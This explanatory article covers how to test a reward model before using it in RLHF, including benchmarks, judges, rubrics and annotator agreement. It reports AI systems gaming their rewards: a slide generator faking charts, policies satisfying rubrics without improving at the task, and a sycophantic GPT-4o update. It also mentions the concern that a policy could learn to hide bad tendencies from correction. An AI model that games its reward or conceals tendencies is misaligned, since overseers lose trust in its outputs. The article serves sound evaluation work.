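# Testing a reward model before using it to train a policy

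## What a reward model is and how it is used in training

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and rates how good the answer is, usually with a single number. Developers use reward models to train AI assistants. A language model first learns to predict the next word of internet text, which is a different skill from answering questions well. Nobody has found a formula for a good answer that a computer could maximize directly, so developers ask people or other AI systems to compare answers. They fit a reward model to these comparisons, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for what it does.

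The full procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. Parts of the procedure have since changed, but its details are public, and later methods are easiest to understand by how they differ from it.

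### Collecting preference pairs

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers themselves. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on those demonstrations (about 13,000 training prompts) gave a passable assistant, which served as the starting policy. For each of some 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking breaks down into preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with a label marking the better one. Four ranked answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36, so ranking produces many pairs with little work.

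Many teams show raters only two answers at a time and ask them to mark their preference on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers commonly keep only which answer was preferred, and discard how strongly, before training. He also points out that the answer labelled "chosen" in a dataset was only judged better than the one labelled "rejected", and both may be wrong.

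Language models differ in how they phrase and lay out answers, so Lambert recommends having people compare answers from the policy itself or a closely related model, though he concedes that the need for this is not well documented. His example of a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, and many teams new to RLHF instead use AI-generated labels or a reward model that someone else trained.

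### Fitting the reward model

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a small one that outputs a single number, the score. OpenAI's reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, partly because training a reward model of the larger size could be unstable.

To connect scores with human choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

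P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring response's chance rises to 73% when the scores differ by 1, 88% when they differ by 2, and 95% when they differ by 3. Because the differences add up, the formula assumes that if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A beats C 88% of the time. Labellers' actual preferences may not fit this assumption. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well, which seems about right.

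Fitting means adjusting the reward model's parameters until it gives high probability to the choices people actually made. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is −log P(chosen beats rejected). The loss is 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 points and 2.13 when it trails by 2 points, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly account for most of the adjustment. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the model overfitted within a single pass over the data, because pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. They fixed this by keeping each prompt's pairs together in one training step.

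The loss depends only on the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so adding 5 to all of those scores leaves it unchanged. A score of 3.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and training does not guarantee that 3.2 on a question about tax law is comparable with 3.2 on a request for a poem. Before using their reward model, Ouyang and colleagues shifted its scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

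### Optimizing the policy

The reward model is then used to train the policy. The policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For InstructGPT, OpenAI ran this loop on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. At this stage the reward model's scores are the only substitute for the contractors' judgments, so the policy can learn the reward model's errors.

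Developers therefore put the policy on a leash. The policy does not maximize the raw score but the score minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point:

score(answer) − β · log( p_now(answer) / p_start(answer) )

Here p_now and p_start are the probabilities that the current policy and the starting policy give to that answer, and β sets the size of the penalty for drift. The average of the logarithm over the current policy's answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, in units called nats. If the starting policy opens half its answers with a greeting and the trained policy opens all of them with one, and nothing else changes, the KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.7 nats.

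*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used β = 0.05 in its experiments, and 0.0325 with larger reward models, which earlier work had suggested are harder to exploit. At 0.05, an answer has to become e^20 times more likely than it was at the start before the penalty reaches one point. Spread over an answer of 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), that makes each token about 10% more likely, so a policy can change a good deal while losing only one point of score.

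A developer can also optimize against a reward model without training the policy. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from a policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. For example, an assistant might draft 16 replies to a question about visa rules and show the user only the top-scoring one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the resulting KL divergence from the original policy as log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 nats for n = 16 and about 5.9 for n = 1,000. The paper also reports that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar effect, so KL values for the two methods are not directly comparable.

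Some training methods don't use a reward model. Direct preference optimization, one of the methods surveyed in *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, so there is no separate model to test.

### How the optimization goes wrong

The reward model is a proxy for the real goal, and a policy under training will find where the two differ. Reward hacking is getting a high reward through behaviour the designers did not want. *CogEvol* (2026) describes an example from a system that generates teaching slides. Part of the reward came from rules about the geometry of charts, and the policy learned to fake charts out of styled text, which the rules did not cover. The developers added a penalty for fake charts. Their rules went through five versions in all, each closing a gap the policy had just learned to exploit.

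Overoptimization is the stage at which further gains in the reward model's score make true quality worse. For example, a summarizing policy that has learned to pad its summaries may keep scoring higher long after readers start to like the summaries less. Observing this requires a gold reward, a more trusted measure of quality that the policy does not train against. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the gold reward and found that its score rose and then fell as optimization continued. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) describe the same effect as a KL budget, beyond which true performance can level off or decline.

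The two terms overlap but are not the same. A policy can hack the reward on a handful of prompts while its average quality is still improving, and a developer who watches only averages will miss it. In *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model agree with nearly anything users told it, including one user's claim to be a god and a prophet. The training run had looked healthy on OpenAI's metrics, but the company withdrew the update three days after release.

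### Judges, rubrics and verifiers

The kind of reward model described so far, a scalar reward model, is trained with a Bradley–Terry loss and outputs a single number without giving reasons. A generative judge is a language model that writes an assessment and then a verdict, which developers can use as the reward. One widely copied judge prompt, which Lambert reprints, instructs the model to compare two responses for helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore their order and length, and end with a letter indicating the winner or a tie. Other judges score one answer at a time.

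A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain, which a judge with only general instructions has to infer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a strong language model writes a checklist for each prompt, using reference answers in place of expert supervision, and a judge estimates the reward from the checklist. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write research reports, the judge marks each item 0, 0.5 or 1. An answer with marks of 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 on five equally weighted items would score 0.7.

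Finally, a programmatic verifier is ordinary code that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs a program against a set of tests. People write its rules by hand instead of fitting it to preferences, and a policy can find loopholes in hand-written rules too, as the fake charts show.

According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), developers generally use verifiers for mathematics and coding, and rubrics for open-ended tasks, though rubrics depend strongly on the quality of the judge. Developers' technical reports from this year mostly match this description, but the differences matter to anyone planning a test.

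*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For everything else, it replaces scalar reward models with a generative judge and rubric-guided data. The policy itself is the judge, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and its answering together. A test done before this training therefore covers only the initial version of the judge.

*GLM-5* (2026) uses a mixture of rules, generative judges and "outcome reward models". Developers use that last term loosely, but here it probably means learned models that score the finished answer directly. The mixture is used because outcome models are efficient and give steady signals but are easier to hack, while judges are harder to hack but give noisier scores. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) chooses the type of reward by task. It uses rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, model-based verifiers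 for science and mathematics, a judge that compares each answer with a fixed reference answer for tasks that can't be verified, and a rubric judge for research reports. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent, gives a rubric judge nine times the weight of an executable verifier and relies on the verifier to limit reward hacking.

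These reports are weak evidence of what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do in practice. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in several production systems and adds that developers often document them only in part. Still, it is fairly clear that for open-ended work, judges and rubrics have taken over much of what scalar models used to do.

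Judges that use rubrics are still proxies. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges given the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the model from before training, even when training used a stronger verifier. The policy had become better at satisfying the rubric, but it is doubtful that it had improved at the task. A judge with a rubric therefore needs testing as much as a scalar reward model does.

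### An invented example

A fictional team will serve as the running example. The team, its assistant and any results attributed to them are made up.

The team has a question-answering assistant fine-tuned on demonstrations and an 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model. The team trained the reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs drawn from the assistant's own answers. The reward model's size is realistic, since *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) includes Skywork-Reward, an 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model, among the leading reward models it uses for comparison.

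The team has not yet trained a policy against its reward model and must decide whether to start reinforcement learning with it. If the model scores long or confident answers too highly, for example, training will teach the assistant to produce them. Before training starts, the team can give the model any prompt and answer and see the score.

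## Why test the reward model and not only the policy

The fictional team could skip testing the reward model and test only the assistant that training produces. It will have to test the assistant anyway, because that is what people will use. The case for testing the reward model as well goes back to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written mostly at DeepMind. The agenda divides training into learning what to achieve, which is the reward model's role, and learning how to achieve it, which is the policy's. Developers can then assess separately whether the reward model captures what people want and whether the policy is good at achieving it.

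Leike and colleagues illustrate this with nine Atari games, where the game supplies the true score. Rewards learned from human preferences match that score closely in Beamrider, Hero and Q*bert, and poorly in Private Eye, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. A developer can see from this comparison alone which reward models need more work. Leike and colleagues also expect a reward model to be easier to interpret and debug than a policy, provided that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior" (their Assumption 2).

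Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, give another reason to examine the objective, which may be simpler than the means of reaching it. They borrow an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a visitor being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city can't predict a single turn but can predict where the car will end up. Michaud and colleagues expect human objectives to be too complicated to write down by hand. But they expect that complexity to stay roughly constant while AI systems grow more capable and harder to follow, so the advantage of examining the objective would increase over time.

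The two arguments and the practical case for testing early rest on four claims: that evaluating is easier than producing, that the objective is simpler than the behaviour, that developers can tell a fault in the reward from a fault in the training, and that a fault takes less work to fix before training. Any one of these claims could be false even if the others are true.

### Evaluating and producing

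Leike and colleagues support Assumption 2 with an analogy from computer science. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip through a network of points that visits each point exactly once. Known algorithms can take exponential time to find one, but checking a proposed one is quick. Most computer scientists believe this gap between solving and checking is real for a large class of problems (the conjecture that P and NP differ). Peer review is a looser example, since judging a research paper usually takes less work than writing it.

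Leike and colleagues also name an exception. Checking a bare "yes" or "no" can take as much work as answering the question. They argue that the assumption holds again when the user asks for an explanation, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to come up with.

A trained network can also judge answers that it cannot write. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, used a one-billion-parameter language model to build reward models that tell Hamiltonian cycles from other orderings of the same points. A scalar reward model picked the true cycle in 98.0% of test pairs, and a reward model that took its scores from the language model's own probabilities picked it in 99.3%. When that same language model had to generate cycles, it produced no correct ones, even for the graphs it had trained on.

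Unlike a Hamiltonian cycle, most of what people ask an assistant for has no exact definition. Leike and colleagues give examples of outcomes that people struggle to evaluate, such as machine code or the delayed effects of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem. They suggest having AI systems help the evaluator, which leaves the developer with more learned models to test.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets a higher standard. It requires a verifier to track the truth, to take far less effort than generating an answer, and to stay reliable when a policy trains against it. It argues that such verifiers exist only where formal rules settle the matter, as in proof checkers, program execution and games, and that human raters, reward models and language-model judges all fail under enough optimization. That claim depends on how much optimization counts as enough. Peer reviewers mostly read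 papers by people trying to do good research, but a reward model has to judge answers that training has selected for scoring well with that same model, which is harder than ordinary evaluation. Assumption 2 is much more plausible for typical answers than for answers selected this way.

### Objectives and the networks that represent them

A network that evaluates behavior isn't necessarily easier to understand than a policy that produces it, even if evaluating is the easier task. "Get to the airport" is a short sentence, but a reward model for that goal is a network that must recognize airports and all the ways of arriving at one that the passenger would object to.

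In practice the reward model, like the policy, is a language model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers commonly use reward models at least as complex as the policy, and often start both from the same model. InstructGPT's much smaller reward model was an exception. So a reward model isn't necessarily simpler than the policy, and making it larger does not make it safe. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a search that reliably found poor answers to which a reward model as large as Nemotron 340B gave high scores.

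The simplicity claim may still be right in a weaker sense. Fitting a reward model and then training a policy against it can't add any information to the preference pairs, and may lose some. Yet this two-stage method usually beats training the policy directly on the pairs. Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations and found most support for the idea that, where checking is easier than solving, it takes less preference data to learn a relatively simple reward function than to learn the complicated policy that does well by it. This can hold even when the reward model and the policy have the same architecture. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) adds constructed examples in which the simpler reward takes fewer samples to learn. These results concern how much data it takes to learn a function, not how hard it is to read the 8 billion parameters that compute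 it.

The better argument for testing the reward model, to my mind the one that survives, would not need it to be simple at all.

Testing a reward model directly requires only that it return a score for whatever text a tester gives it. Lambert makes this point in *Why reward models are key for alignment*, a 2024 post on his newsletter Interconnects. For example, a tester can write two answers that differ in political viewpoint and see at once which one the reward model scores higher.

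Getting the same information from a policy takes more work. Suppose the trained assistant invents a visa fee in one answer out of 10,000. The team would need to sample about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing this even once. With the reward model, the team writes one answer with an invented fee and one without, and scores both. The scores show whether training will reward the assistant for inventing fees, but not how often it will do so, and the team has to think of testing for invented fees first.

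A reward model can be easy to query but hard to understand. Lambert fed a publicly available reward model a sentence one word at a time and could not explain the pattern of scores. "I love to" scored 2.17, and "I love to walk" scored −0.39. The unfinished "I love to walk the dog, what do you" scored 2.38, while the complete question, ending in "like?", scored 1.30. The model learned from whole answers, so its odd scores on half-sentences may do little harm in training, but a dozen queries were enough to reveal them.

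### Telling a faulty reward from faulty training

Michaud and colleagues point out that when a policy behaves badly after training, it is often unclear from its behaviour whether the reward was wrong or the reinforcement learning failed to find a good policy. A separate reward model gives developers a way to find out.

Suppose the team runs a short trial and the assistant starts giving confident, wrong answers about visa rules. The team can write a correct and suitably cautious answer to one of those questions, then score both answers with the reward model. If the wrong answer scores higher, the reward model is at fault, and more training will probably make things worse. The fault may come from the preference labels. If the people who labelled the pairs liked confident answers, the reward model has learned their labels accurately, and the team should check the labels. If the correct answer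 scores higher, the reward model ranked this pair correctly but the assistant did not learn to give such answers, perhaps because the run was too short or the KL penalty too strong.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real case of this kind. OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, an optional style setting, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

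That attribution is very clear, but it doesn't explain all of the behaviour. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI says the habit transferred, and that later training on the model's own outputs may have reinforced it. Testing only the reward could have shown that it favoured goblins, but not that goblins would turn up in ordinary conversations.

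The separation is imperfect in other ways. Michaud and colleagues found in simple simulated worlds that a reward model can compute the wrong thing and still train a good policy. Leike and colleagues warn of a "reward-result gap", in which a correct reward produces a bad policy. Scoring the answers can locate the source of a particular fault, but it can't predict everything the policy will do.

### Catching the fault before training

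If the team finds before reinforcement learning that its reward model overrates confident answers, it can relabel some pairs, refit the model and test again. If it finds out afterward, it also has to repeat the reinforcement learning, and users may already have seen the results.

In the goblin case, the delay spanned several releases. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly after launching GPT-5.1, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, but did not find it especially alarming. It traced the cause only after the habit had worsened with GPT-5.4. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to stop the new model from talking about goblins. The goblins were harmless, but a reward that favoured something worse could have affected as many releases.

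The comparison that exposed the faulty reward was simple enough to run before any training. But OpenAI ran it because users and employees had already noticed goblins in the model's outputs, and probably no one would have thought to check for them beforehand. Testing the policy gives the team suspicions to check in the reward model, which is one reason to test both.

Some faults also show up only when a policy is optimized against the reward model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimized policy's answers. If the policy starts using styles or loopholes that were rare in the preference data, the reward model has to extrapolate, and a test on answers from before optimization won't measure how well it does that.

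A tester can look for bad answers that the reward model scores highly before using it to train a policy. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* trains a separate policy to produce such answers, then adds them to the reward model's training data. The paper reports that the repaired reward models made later RLHF more stable and more effective than conventional ones did. This is the most direct evidence for early repair, although it comes from the people who built the method.

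### Whether the reward model has to be robust

The hardest objection to testing a reward model is that its weaknesses may not matter much if people keep correcting it. This objection came up in an exchange about *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post written for the research non-profit FAR.AI by Gleave, who also co-wrote the airport argument.

The post argues that many plans for making AI safe rely on helper models to train or check a main model, and that these plans fail if the main model exploits its helpers. It rates this risk as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, because exploiting the reward model is a way of achieving the training objective. It rates the risk as "low-medium" for imitation learning, because exploiting a helper does little to help a model copy demonstrations. The post also argues that more capable systems are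 unlikely to be robust by default. Its main example is KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human but lost 97% of games to an adversary trained with less than 14% of its computing power.

A commenter on the post disagreed that this was a serious problem for RLHF. When the policy finds a weakness in the reward model, the bad answers show up in the next batch that people label, and training on those labels corrects the reward model. On this view, the reward model only has to be right, on average, about the current policy's answers until developers collect the next batch. Poor robustness then means only that developers need more labels, and the commenter thought that larger models were needing fewer. The labellers do have to be robust, since no amount of labelling helps if the policy can fool them.

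Gleave agreed that the reward model need only be reliable near the current policy, but thought that existing ones fall short even of that. He also thought the number of extra labels might grow exponentially if the reward model doesn't generalize from corrections and people have to correct most weaknesses one at a time. In that case, developers might as well have people score the policy directly instead of using a reward model. He expected this problem when developers use RLHF to teach a model new abilities instead of drawing out ones it already has, because teaching new abilities takes many more training steps than people can keep up with.

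They also disagreed about how much damage a policy that exploits its reward model would do. The commenter expected it to be less useful but not dangerous, and expected companies to fix the problem for commercial reasons. Gleave worried that rewarding bad behaviour even for a while could give the policy a tendency that later corrections would teach it to hide instead of removing. He later conceded that for ordinary RLHF with repeated human feedback, the worst case was probably a policy that moves from one exploit to the next, which is useless but not very dangerous. He was still concerned about tasks too complex for people to judge, because nobody can correct the policy on them.

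They agreed on the point that matters more for deciding whether to test. The commenter thought that long training against a reward model without new human labels was probably hopeless, unless something like a very strong KL penalty held the policy back. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment that supports this. Researchers froze a fully trained reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The reward model's score rose while the game's own score fell sharply.

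How robust a reward model needs to be depends on how often the team will update it. If the team plans to fit the model once and train against it for weeks, it should search hard for weaknesses first. It can tolerate more weaknesses if it will collect new labels every few days, but then it has a new reward model to test each time. Gleave suggested training the policy for a while, having people label its answers, updating the reward model, then returning the policy to its earlier checkpoint and repeating the training. The final policy should then be little affected by having exploited the old reward model. He expected this method to need many more labels than ordinary RLHF.

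### When there is no separate reward model

Under direct preference optimization (DPO), the policy's own probabilities define an implicit reward:

reward(answer) = β · log( p_now(answer) / p_start(answer) )

With β = 0.1, an answer that training has made ten times more likely has a reward of 0.23. A tester can compute this reward for any text, as with an ordinary reward model, but needs both the starting model and the trained one.

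The model that judged Hamiltonian cycles with 99.3% accuracy was an implicit reward model of this kind. It could recognize correct answers without being able to produce them because the formula scores an answer only by how much its probability changed in training. Razin and colleagues prove that such a model can score every correct answer at least δ points above every incorrect one while being at most e^(δ/β) times more likely than the starting model to produce a correct answer. For a lead of one point at β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the starting model produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained one may still need about 45 million.

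DPO, though, loses most of the testing advantage of a separate reward model because it puts the objective and the behaviour in the same parameters. The team can't examine one before training the other, and has no independent score to help distinguish a bad objective from bad training. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy under idealized conditions, where the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. In that case a separate reward model wouldn't change the final policy, but developers could still inspect it before training the policy.

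A commenter on Gleave's post thought direct preference optimization (DPO) should remove the robustness problem, since the policy no longer optimizes against a learned reward model. Gleave suspected that the problem had only become implicit. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives his view some support. It warns that a direct preference objective may have to extrapolate to unfamiliar answers, just as a reward model does.

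Lambert suggests that developers who use DPO can fit an ordinary reward model to the same pairs to study the data. This takes little compute and is probably worthwhile, but the diagnostic model may not share the policy's faults. Razin and colleagues trained explicit reward models and the implicit kind that DPO produces from the same six language models on the same preference data. The implicit ones relied more on the particular words in an answer and performed worse on paraphrased or translated answers, though they performed at least as well as the explicit ones on mathematics and code. If the diagnostic model strongly prefers long answers, the team has learned something about its preference pairs, but it should still check whether the DPO policy learned the same preference.

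A person can read the criteria in a rubric or programmatic verifier and find some flaws without running any tests. A rubric is the closest thing in current practice to a plain instruction. If a team's rubric for visa questions rewards naming the right office and listing the documents, a reader can see before scoring any answers that it has no penalty for an invented fee. But the language model that applies the rubric is as opaque as any scalar reward model, so the team would have to query it to learn how it judges each item.

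A verifier is all code, so a developer can read how it applies its rules as well as the rules themselves. The rules can still have gaps, as the fake charts showed. Some judges, such as DeepSeek-V4's, are not separate from the policy, so a developer who wants to test one has to save copies during the training run and test each of them.

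## Measuring accuracy on typical inputs

The usual first test of a reward model is to give it preference pairs unseen in training and count how often it scores the better answer higher. If it ranks 425 of 500 pairs correctly, its accuracy is 85%. This is an average-case test because the inputs resemble those it will normally have to score, and nobody has picked them to fool it. Scoring a few thousand answers takes very little computing power compared with a training run, but labelling them costs more. The measured accuracy can depend on the choice of pairs as much as on the reward model.

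### Building the test set

The fictional team should start from the prompts it plans to use in reinforcement learning. If 30% of those prompts concern visas and other official procedures, then about 30% of the test prompts should too. If the team can't match that proportion, it should at least know the proportion in each set so that it can reweight the result.

The answers should come from the assistant that the team is about to train. The team can sample two answers to each prompt, using the same settings as in the training run. Answers from other models are easier to get, because public datasets contain many of them, but they can make the test too easy. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *RM-Bench* that many datasets pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's. A reward model can rank such pairs correctly by recognizing the strong model's style. Two answers from the same assistant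 mostly share a style, so the reward model has to compare their content. Some best-of-16 answers are worth adding too, because training will push the assistant toward such answers.

At least three people should label each pair, without seeing one another's choices or the reward model's scores, and the answers should appear in random order. With one label per pair, the team could cover three times as many pairs for the same money, but it couldn't tell a mistake by the reward model from a pair on which people disagree.

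The team should split the data by prompt instead of by pair and set the test prompts aside before fitting the reward model. Pairs drawn from the same ranking share answers, so if some go into training and others into the test, the reward model is tested on answers it was trained on. Near-duplicate prompts cause the same problem when they are split between training and test.

Reusing the test set is a less obvious form of leakage. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of its reward model on the same 500 pairs and keeps the one that scores highest. Even if every version is truly 85% accurate, luck can make the winner look up to 3 points better than it is. Choosing the model on one set and measuring its accuracy on another avoids this problem. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) splits a public benchmark this way, using 100 cases from each of five categories to develop its judges' instructions and the rest for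 testing.

### The public benchmarks

Public benchmarks are no substitute for the team's own test set, but they are free and allow comparison with other reward models.

Reward model benchmarks began with *RewardBench*, released in March 2024 by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research lab. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, in four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Some of the rejected answers look polished but respond to the wrong prompt, and many of the first reward models on the leaderboard did poorly on those.

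RewardBench is now mostly of historical interest. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes scores on it as close to saturation and says the way some answers present their results favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse policies after training.

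For RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write both the right and the wrong answer in most pairs. For factual questions, they prompted it to insert errors into a correct answer and had people check the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled many answers and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. The two answers can differ by a single word. One reward model gave 4.48 to the correct statement that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same statement with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer.

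Every answer in RM-Bench comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Comparing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Normal" accuracy is measured on the three comparisons in which the styles match, "easy" accuracy on the three in which the right answer has the more elaborate style, and "hard" accuracy on the three in which the wrong answer does.

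In 2024, a leading reward model averaged about 70% on RM-Bench, and accuracy on the hard comparisons could be as low as 46.6%, which is worse than chance. Scores have risen considerably since. *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026) lists a version of Skywork-Reward-V2 as the top model, with an average of 96.0% and 93.5% on the hard comparisons, which leaves little room to tell the best models apart. An older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model in the same table averages 67.6%. Its accuracy is 88.9% on the easy comparisons but 42.1% on the hard ones, so it usually favors style when style and substance conflict.

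Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, changed the format. Each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must give the right one the highest score. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are questions that people had really put to chatbots and that earlier benchmarks had not used. The prompts fall into six categories, which get their labels in different ways:

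- **Factuality** (475 prompts): two language models judge each answer, and a label counts only if they agree.
- **Precise instruction following** (160): code checks constraints such as "Answer without the letter u".
- **Math** (183): majority voting among answers suggests the label, and a person verifies it.
- **Safety** (450): a language model applies rubrics, and people verify every item.
- **Focus** (495): the wrong answers respond to a slightly altered prompt, so they are off-topic by construction.
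- **Ties** (102): each question has several right answers, and people check the labels.

Ties has its own scoring rule. For example, the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a good reward model should score all of them above any wrong one. The gap between right and wrong answers should also be larger than the spread among the right ones. Otherwise, training might push the policy more strongly toward always saying "green" than toward answering correctly.

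The overall score is the plain average of the six categories, so the 160 instruction-following prompts count as much as the 495 Focus prompts. The best model in the 2025 paper, another Skywork-Reward-V2, averages 84.1%, with 98.4% on Focus and 66.3% on precise instruction following. *Diffusion Reward Models*, by Wang, He and colleagues (September 2026), has a comparison table in which the top RewardBench 2 score is 78.2%, but the table leaves out the model that reached 84.1%.

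A reward model could get an excellent Safety score just by favoring refusals, because each Safety item compares one answer that declines the request with three that comply. RM-Bench also includes prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where refusing is the wrong answer. Those prompts are useful for a team worried about an overcautious assistant.

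### Tests for judges and agents

Generative judges can take the same tests, but the testing method affects their scores. A judge can see all four answers and pick one, or rate each separately. Malik and colleagues tried both methods and reported the better result for each judge, which slightly favors judges. *Beyond Rubrics* shuffles the four answers and averages three runs. It leaves out Ties, a category that doesn't suit a judge that must pick a single answer, so its averages aren't comparable with those that include Ties.

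JudgeBench contains difficult tasks with objectively correct answers. In the table by Wang and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter scalar model has the highest JudgeBench score at 73.4%, compared with 64.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.8% for GPT-4o. Those two judges date from 2024, so these results are not a reason to rule out trying a current one.

Reward models for agents need different tests because an agent's output is a trajectory, the record of everything it did with its tools to complete a task. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) is a benchmark of trajectory pairs, including cases where the agent should refuse, lacks a suitable tool or has to recover from an error. Every type of reward model tested did much worse on long trajectories. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model can judge individual steps, since an agent can reach the right result after several bad ones. In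 *OSReward* (2026), a judge reads the record of a computer-use task and decides whether the agent succeeded. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate of the 27 reference judges, followed by GPT-5.5.

Accuracy can be misleading on success-or-failure tests. If 70% of the trajectories failed, a judge that always outputs "fail" is 70% accurate. A tester should report how many failures the judge passes and how many successes it rejects. A policy can learn to exploit a judge that passes failures, while rejecting successes mostly wastes good examples.

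Other benchmarks are narrower. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) covers long answers, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) argues that general benchmarks overlook preferences that depend on the user. For example, a short answer about visa categories might suit an immigration lawyer but confuse a first-time applicant. If the assistant will know who is asking, the test prompts should include that information.

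### Chance and disagreement

A reward model that guesses gets 50% on pairs and 25% on four-answer items, so scores on the two formats are not directly comparable. If a reward model picks the right answer out of four 80% of the time, it ranks the right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one between 80% and 93% of the time. The figure is 80% if, whenever the model fails, it prefers all three wrong answers to the right one, and 93% if it prefers only one. An 80% score on RewardBench 2 is therefore at least as good as 80% on similar pairs, and possibly much better.

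The highest possible score is often well below 100%, because people disagree. Suppose that on every pair a fraction q of annotators prefers the more popular answer. Two annotators picked at random will agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

Wang and colleagues cite annotator agreement of about 63% on Anthropic-HH, a widely used set of preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. Setting the formula equal to 0.63 gives q ≈ 0.75, so a reward model that always predicted the more popular answer would match a single annotator's label only about 75% of the time. If annotators were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, that ceiling would drop to 63%. A reward model that scored 95% on labels like these would probably have been trained on them.

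The main reason to pay for several labels per pair is that they raise the highest accuracy a reward model can be expected to score against the labels. If each annotator has a 75% chance of picking the more popular answer on every pair, the majority of three annotators picks it about 85% of the time, and the majority of five about 90%. More labels don't help on pairs where opinion is evenly split, and the team should report those separately.

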